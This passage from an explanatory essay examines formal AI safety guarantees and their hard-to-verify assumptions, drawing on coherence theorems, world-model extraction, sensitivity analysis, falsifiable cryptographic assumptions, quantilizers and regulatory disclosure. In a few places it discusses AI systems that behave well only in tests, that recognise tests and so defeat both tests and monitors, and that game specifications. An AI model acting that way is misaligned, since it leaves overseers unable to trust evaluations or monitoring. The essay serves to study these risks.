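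"The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content" proves that a theory's falsifiable closure, which is its empirical content, can always be written as rules of the form "for all objects, certain simple facts never hold together". For example, a theory about an image classifier might claim that the classifier never labels an entirely black picture "dog", and that it gets some possible picture wrong. The first claim has the required form, and a single black picture labelled "dog" would refute it. No finite number of correct answers can refute the second, because the mistake could always be on a picture nobody has tried. The falsifiable closure therefore keeps the first claim and drops the second.

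The same test shows that the claim about utility rules out nothing unless we restrict what utility can depend on. Suppose an agent chooses between an apple and a banana on Monday and again on Tuesday. There are four possible records: apple twice, banana twice, or one of each in either order. If utility can depend on the whole history, every record maximises some utility function, so the claim rules out none of them. If utility depends only on which fruit the agent gets, and the agent is never indifferent, the claim rules out both records in which the agent switches, because it can't prefer apples to bananas and also bananas to apples. If utility can also depend on the day, the agent may prefer apples on Mondays and bananas on Tuesdays, and all four records are possible again.

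The agent might also switch because it doesn't care which fruit it gets. Charging a penny for each swap rules out that explanation. If the agent pays to exchange a banana for an apple and then pays to change back, no utility function that depends only on its final fruit and money, and always favours more money, fits its choices.

The theorem therefore has testable implications only when combined with an assumption about what preferences may depend on. Shah's critics think an assumption of this kind is reasonable for capable agents. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that his argument is sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is at least a pressure towards such behaviour.

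There is a good case that trained systems will have preferences about results. Developers train and sell systems for results such as working programs and correct proofs, and a system that wastes its resources going in circles will produce fewer of them. Preferences about results can also be simple to specify. "More working programs" takes three words, whereas a utility function that singles out one exact history is about as long as a record of that history. If training favours simple patterns, it should favour preferences about results.

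But no coherence theorem establishes these claims about training. Other pressures could also outweigh a pressure towards goal-directedness. Many people care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself. For example, someone who gives up money to keep a promise isn't maximising a utility function over final bank balances. Developers might want an AI that finishes its task unless somebody asks it to stop, and its preferences would then depend on whether anybody had asked. An assumption strict enough to rule out all preferences about the past would exclude this AI along with the spinning robot.

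### Competence and world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if its regret stays below a limit on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. A typical goal is to steer the environment into a desired state. The theorem makes no assumption about the form of the agent's preferences. It covers environments that the agent can observe completely and in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

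A simple case shows how competence leads to an error bound. Suppose pressing a button turns a light green with an unknown probability p and red otherwise. Before pressing it n times, the agent must move left or right. Moving left succeeds if the light turns green at most k times, and moving right succeeds if it turns green more than k times. Call the agent competent if, for every k, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

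When k is far below np, the expected number of green lights, moving left would almost always fail, so a competent agent moves right. When k is far above np, it moves left. Someone who knows nothing about the button can therefore estimate p by counting the values of k from 0 to n − 1 for which the agent moves right and dividing by n. A standard inequality about averages shows that the error of this estimate is at most

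√(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ))).

If p is 0.5 and n is 100, an observer can estimate p to within 0.05 from a perfect agent's moves, and to within about 0.07 from those of an agent with half the best possible success rate. If n is 1, the error can be as large as 0.5 even for a perfect agent, which is no better than guessing that p is 0.5. Competence at longer goals therefore reveals much more about what the agent has learned.

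Richens and colleagues describe algorithms that extract a world model from a general agent. Their theorem establishes that the agent's policy contains the information in that model. It doesn't follow that the network has a separate part that works as a simulator, or that researchers could find the model by reading the weights.

One bad result can refute the assumption that the agent is competent on every goal in the set, but tests can prove it only if the set is small enough to test completely. In the button example, though, if the agent moves the wrong way for 1 in 20 values of k, the estimate shifts by at most another 5 percentage points, so tests on a random sample of goals are useful evidence.

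Regret is harder to measure than success. With the button, testers can calculate it, because if moving left succeeds 30% of the time, moving right would have succeeded 70% of the time. But they could also learn p directly by counting the green lights during those tests. For more complicated goals, testers generally can't calculate regret unless they already know how the environment works. The assumption is therefore easiest to check in games and simulations, where engineers already have a world model. This makes the theorem hardest to apply where an extracted model would be most useful. The theorem still isn't circular, because it concerns what the agent has learned rather than what the testers know.

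The result partly supports Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that an AI capable of carrying out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. If researchers could extract the AI's model of the world, they might use it in a safety proof. But an agent can't observe a hospital or a city completely, and it would need extraordinary competence for researchers to learn the probabilities of rare events from its behavior. If p is one in a million, the bound in the button example falls to the size of p only when n reaches a million. The agent would have to be competent at goals that take a million presses before researchers could use its moves to estimate even roughly how often the rare event happens.

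## Ways to handle assumptions that cannot be verified

Researchers can extract a world model from an agent only if the agent is competent at goals that may be too long to test. Each of the other kinds of theorem also has an assumption that is harder to support than its other assumptions.

| Kind of theorem | What it proves | Least certain assumption | How people can check it | What remains if it fails |
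|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness certificates | No small change to an input alters its label | The deployed system does the arithmetic that the verifier analysed | Inspect the software and compare the margin with the rounding error | Usually the same label, unless the margin is tiny or an attacker chose the weights |
| Error bounds from samples | The average error rate is below a limit | Cases in use come from the same source as the sample | Compare new cases with old ones, mostly after deployment | A bound for the old source only |
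| Limits of testing | Tests can't distinguish a good system from one that behaves well only in tests | Training could plausibly produce the second kind | Study what training produces | Clean tests become good evidence again |
| Proofs about a world model | The system never, or rarely, violates its specification | The model includes every effect that matters | Observations can refute it but not prove it | Whatever protection margins, monitors and backups give |
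| Bayesian guarantees | Total prediction error, or the risk of a new kind of harm, is limited | The truth is among the hypotheses | Comparing predictions with data can refute it | Predictions almost as good as the best hypothesis's, but no guarantee about actions |
| Debate training | Honesty wins at equilibrium | Training came very close to equilibrium | Training stronger opponents can refute it | Possibly no limit on false answers |
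| Indifferent predictor | Training rarely produces a dangerous predictor | Dangerous predictors are extremely rare among equally accurate ones | Searches in toy worlds can refute it | No useful bound |
| Power-seeking | Most rearrangements of rewards favour keeping options open | Training selects goals roughly as the count does | Train many small agents and count | A fact about reward functions that predicts little about a particular agent |

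People who rely on a guarantee have four ways to handle the assumptions in the third column, which more theorems won't settle. They can include their doubt about an assumption in the final estimate, work out how wrong the assumption can be before the conclusion fails, state the assumption in a form that critics could refute, or replace it with one about something measurable.

### Doubt about the argument itself

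When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the argument may be far more likely to contain a flaw than the disaster is to happen. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

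Suppose a theorem limits the probability of disaster to one in a million if its assumptions hold, and an engineer is 95% confident that they do. If the engineer knows nothing about what happens when the assumptions fail, the probability of disaster in that case could be as high as 1, so the overall bound is about 5%. Improving the theorem's limit to one in a billion would still leave the overall bound at about 5%. Similarly, when 1% of real cases come from an untested region, extra tests elsewhere barely help.

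The 5% is an upper limit, and the real risk may be far lower, because a system can be harmless even if its safety argument is wrong. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if the argument is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Using a low value for P(X | not A) requires a separate reason, such as a backup that doesn't depend on the theorem.

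Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often arguments are flawed. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best journals. The rate of serious errors is probably higher, since many never lead to a retraction. For new theorems about AI, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be optimistic. The first version of the theorem about prover-estimator debate contained an error, and Than and Phan's generalization bound seems to contain one too.

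Physicists faced the same problem before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up. One analysis put the risk that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, over a million times the estimated risk. The analysis did have a flaw. It ignored that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however often natural collisions destroy planets. Two researchers noticed this only after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

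Extremely small probabilities are therefore hard to take at face value. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing a possible black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10^−40. LawZero's illustrative bound of 10^−20,000 is far smaller, but it relies on an independence assumption. If there is a 1% chance that this assumption is false, and nothing else is known to keep the predictor safe, the bound rises to about 1%.

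Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. A computer-checked proof makes calculation errors very unlikely, but it doesn't prevent model errors like this one.

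A second argument can help if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. The LHC's safety analysis argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unable to shed their charge, and that if both claims were wrong, cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two safety arguments for an AI system each have an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 0.25%. But a system that recognises tests could defeat both the tests and a monitor that developers validated with those tests, which would keep the chance of both failing near 5%.

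One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million. A more practical weakness is that the engineer's 95% is a judgement that no theorem supports. The calculation is still useful because it shows that this judgement, not the theorem's figure of one in a million, determines the answer.

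### How wrong the assumption can be

Researchers can calculate how badly an assumption would have to fail to overturn a conclusion, rather than guess how probable the assumption is. This is called sensitivity analysis. In a famous example, smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, but sceptics suggested that a hidden factor, such as a gene, might cause both the smoking and the cancer. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, cites the 1959 reply by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues.

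Suppose smoking is harmless, and a gene multiplies the risk of cancer by r. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the gene, smokers' risk relative to non-smokers' is

(1 + p₁(r − 1)) / (1 + p₀(r − 1)).

This is at most p₁/p₀ for any r, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need it. A gene so strongly linked to smoking was very hard to believe in, so nobody had to prove that no such gene exists.

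The statistician Paul Rosenbaum later developed a general method for calculating how much hidden bias a conclusion from matched pairs can withstand. Suppose researchers match smokers with similar non-smokers and find 100 pairs in which exactly one person became ill, and in 80 of them it was the smoker. If smoking had no effect and the matching were perfect, they would expect about 50. Now suppose hidden differences could make one member of a pair's odds of being the smoker up to Γ times the other's. If smoking had no effect, the probability of 80 or more such pairs would be at most 0.3% with Γ = 2, but could reach 15% with Γ = 3. The researchers could therefore still conclude that smoking has an effect if Γ is 2, but not if it is 3.

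These numbers don't show whether a bias that large exists. *Secondhand smoke exposure and current tobacco and/or nicotine use among adolescents* found that exposed teenagers in Kenya and Nigeria were 2.26 times as likely to use tobacco or nicotine. A hidden factor could explain this away only if it were associated with both exposure and use by a ratio of at least 3.95. The main analysis couldn't include whether the teenagers' friends or parents smoked, and these could plausibly matter that much. The Kenyan result was weaker still because it was compatible with no association.

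For a theorem about AI, the proof often gives the equivalent number. In the hospital example, one unfamiliar letter in five thousand uses up the guarantee's margin. Developers should publish this number with the guarantee, because an outsider who doesn't understand the proof may still be able to judge whether that many letters are unfamiliar.

### Reporting a range

The economist Charles Manski starts with no assumption about what the data leave out and reports every answer that remains possible. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as partially identified if the data are compatible with more than one value of it.

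Suppose half of a group of patients choose to take a drug and 70% of them recover, while 50% of the other half recover. If everyone had taken the drug, the overall recovery rate would have been between 35% and 85%, depending on how many of the patients who went without it would have recovered with it. If nobody had taken it, the rate would have been between 25% and 75%. The drug's effect is therefore between −40 and +60 percentage points. If researchers assume that the drug never prevents recovery, the range shrinks to between 0 and 60 points. If they instead assume that the two groups were alike to begin with, the effect is exactly 20 points.

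Each added assumption makes the answer more precise but less believable, so showing what each one adds lets readers stop at the last assumption they accept. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes Manski's principle that the "credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes careful study of what each stronger assumption adds as the pillar of Manski's approach.

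Researchers can also relax some assumptions by degrees. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) uses a number c to do this for a type of economic model, where 0 imposes the assumption in full and a large enough value removes it. If the data contradict the full assumption, researchers can find the smallest c at which the data no longer contradict the relaxed assumption, and continue from there instead of abandoning the model.

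The same approach works for decisions nobody has tried. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) estimates how a different way of assigning reviewers to papers would have turned out. Pairings that the old method never made have no recorded results, so the paper fills in the lowest possible score to get one end of the range and the highest to get the other. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) derives such bounds for decision policies in general. If a new AI system would take an untried action in 3% of cases and results are scored from 0 to 1, the range is 0.03 wide before allowing for sampling error.

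That range may be narrow enough for recommending films, but it is far too wide for preventing disasters. Partial identification shows how much of a reassuring figure comes from data and how much from an assumption, but it doesn't make such a system safer.

### Assumptions that critics can refute

Ranges like these can also show that a world model is wrong. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) applies Manski's bounds to digital twins, simulations of particular real processes. Suppose a simulation predicted that 90% of the patients above would recover if everyone took the drug. It would be wrong, because the highest possible figure is 85%, whatever reasons the patients had for choosing the drug. A prediction of 60% would pass this check but could still be wrong.

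Cryptographers have studied how to make assumptions refutable. Most of their security proofs assume that a problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, is too hard for any attacker to solve, and nobody can prove that such problems are hard. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Naor (2003) imagines a cryptographer called Alice who presents a new signature scheme and an assumption from which its security follows. Her colleague Bob wonders whether the assumption is any weaker than "this signature scheme is secure".

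Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how easily a public challenge could reveal that they are false. Someone publishes a problem that a critic can solve if the assumption is false, and the critic must be able to prove to everyone that the solution is correct. The solution must also be evidence against the assumption, since otherwise a critic could solve the problem without casting doubt on the assumption. The last column of the table gives rough counterparts for AI, which are not Naor's.

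| Class | What the challenger has to do | Naor's example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Publish a short problem and quickly check the answer | Factoring is hard | A robustness certificate is correct |
| Falsifiable | Do the same, with work that may grow in proportion to how rare the weakness is | The RSA problem, which is related to factoring, is hard | Nobody can tell tests from real use |
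| Somewhat falsifiable | Run the critic's own program and see whether it succeeds | A widely used kind of cipher is secure | No opponent could do much better than Bob in a debate |
| None of these | Possibly never find out whether the critic has succeeded | Any program that produces certain pairs of numbers must "know" a secret number | Dangerous predictors are extremely rare |

The difference between the first two classes matters when a weakness is rare. If one large number in a million is easy to factor, a single random number will almost certainly not reveal the weakness. Publishing a million numbers would reveal it, but Naor describes a short challenge that can be used instead, which lets the critic choose from about that many numbers.

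To refute a robustness certificate, a critic can submit an altered picture within the permitted distance, and anyone can check it by running the network. To find out whether people or models can tell tests from real use, researchers can publish a mixture of transcripts from both and keep the labels secret. Naor suggests a very similar challenge for random-number generators, in which critics try to distinguish a generator's output from truly random strings. *EvalDetectBench* was in effect a challenge of this kind, and language models did well enough on it to refute the assumption that tests are indistinguishable from real use.

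A debate challenge would take more work. Developers could publish a fixed Alice, invite anyone to submit a better Bob, and run the two against each other. But if the payoff varies by about 1 from debate to debate, measuring the average to within 0.0001 takes about 100 million debates. Even a critic who found a real error in LawZero's predictor might be unable to prove it, because nobody can compute the ideal posterior outside toy worlds.

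Naor also asked for falsifiable assumptions about what human users can do. Debate theorems need such assumptions because they depend on people judging the final claims correctly. Critics could test this by submitting claims that they expect judges to get wrong, as long as someone can look up the answers afterwards.

An assumption in the first class can still be false. Cryptographers trust that factoring is hard mainly because many able people have failed to find a fast method. Naor admits that the classification ignores this history, though public challenges help to create one. Most AI assumptions have hardly any such history. With AI, unlike factoring, an accident may also be what shows that an assumption about deployment is false, so a challenge is useful only if critics can refute the assumption without causing harm.

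Even in cryptography, the value of conditional proofs is controversial. In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) examined several typical results and found convincing informal reasons to reject some of the conclusions, though other results agreed with common sense. They argued that the theorem-and-proof style often has limited relevance to real security and produces misleading papers. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, their overview of fifteen years of such critiques, lists inadequate definitions among the problems. For example, a definition may ignore side channels such as a chip's power use, which an attacker can measure to learn a secret key without solving the hard problem that the proof relies on.

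Menezes has also criticised loose proofs. Suppose a proof turns any one-year attack on a system into a way to factor a number in a million years. Confidence that nobody can factor the number in a thousand years then does not rule out the attack, even though the theorem and its assumption are both true.

Some theorists replied as angrily as the verification researchers had replied to Fetzer, and accused the critics of misunderstanding the field. As with verified software, though, defenders can use the proofs to decide where to look, since an attacker must either refute the assumption or do something the definition doesn't cover. This works only if people state the assumption prominently. Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, complained in *On Cryptographic Assumptions* that his colleagues needed to learn this from complexity theory, where stating a conditional result without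 its condition would be "unthinkable".

### Quantilizers

Sometimes researchers can redesign a system so that its guarantee depends on something easier to measure. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring plan may find one that scores well only because the score leaves something out. For example, it may find a way to make money on the stock market that causes a crash. Proving that the score leaves nothing out is hopeless. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that doesn't need this assumption. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it.

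A q-quantilizer starts with a baseline distribution over actions, such as how often people would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top-ranked ones that make up a fraction q of the baseline probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its baseline probability. With q = 0.01 and 10,000 equally likely plans, it picks at random from the top 100.

A quantilizer with parameter q never chooses an action more than 1/q times as often as the baseline does. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's under any cost function that is never negative, including ones nobody has thought of. If the baseline has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance. It reaches that limit only when all the disastrous actions are in the top 1%. MIRI adds that quantilizers are optimal among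 strategies with this kind of limit on cost.

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that costs are never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to actions with hidden benefits of up to c, but the bound on expected cost then rises by c(1 − q)/q, which is 99 when c = 1 and q = 0.01. The guarantee weakens because the baseline's average can look good when many ordinary actions have small hidden benefits that offset terrible ones, and the quantilizer may keep only the terrible ones. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

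Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the given score differed from the real goal. In all three, they did better than systems that maximised the score, but they did clearly better than plain imitation of the demonstrations in only one. In the pinball game, the only one for which the guarantee held in theory, they did somewhat worse than imitation. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the trained networks only approximated a quantilizer, but Carey's abstract overstates the results in claiming that quantilization outperformed the baselines.

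Users still need to know that the baseline's expected harm is low. Showing that it causes a disaster at most once in a million actions requires about three million harmless actions. Records of human work might supply that many, but the AI would have to act in circumstances similar to those in the records. An action that is harmless when one person takes it may be harmful when a million copies of an AI take it on the same day.

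Developers would probably also have to learn the baseline from data, and a model that imitates people may assign a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a harmful action that people would never take. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking that action in each decision. This is much safer than using a maximiser, which might take it every time, but at that rate the quantilizer would have a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 independent decisions.

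MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and the system quantilizes each separately with q = 0.01, the probability of that sequence can rise by a factor of 100³, or a million. A sequence that the baseline produces once in a million attempts could become certain. Applying the method once to whole plans limits the increase to a factor of 100, but the baseline must then consist of whole plans, and people have carried out far fewer of those than individual choices.

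### Declaring the assumptions

These methods work only on assumptions that someone has written down. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that when regulation relies on tests of AI systems, developers should have to publish and justify the assumptions behind the tests, and outside experts should review the justifications.

Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind tests of an existing model: that the testers have thought of every way it could cause serious harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real harmful ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Predictions about future models need seven more, including that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers could justify several of these assumptions for misuse by people, whose methods experts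 can anticipate. They see no way at present to justify some of them for AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might find a way to cause harm that no human considered.

Barnett and Thiergart would halt development of high-risk systems if the assumptions don't hold "with very high probability". They say developers can't currently show this, so a strict regulator might have to stop much of the frontier work at once. Someone who rejects that rule can still accept the rest of the proposal. Barnett and Thiergart also say that tests are worth running without justified assumptions, as long as nobody presents the results as proof of safety.

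*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar document called a Validity Case. The provider is responsible for evidence about what the system can do, and the organisation that uses the system is responsible for showing that this evidence applies locally. This division is sensible because the maker of a letter-sorting system can't know which clinics write to a particular hospital. The paper recommends independent assessors where the consequences are severe or the assumptions are contested, and warns that filling in a checklist doesn't connect the evidence to the claim.

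Existing rules partly address the disclosure of assumptions. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to justify why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is close to declaring their assumptions. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, but developers can easily leave assumptions out of the summaries.
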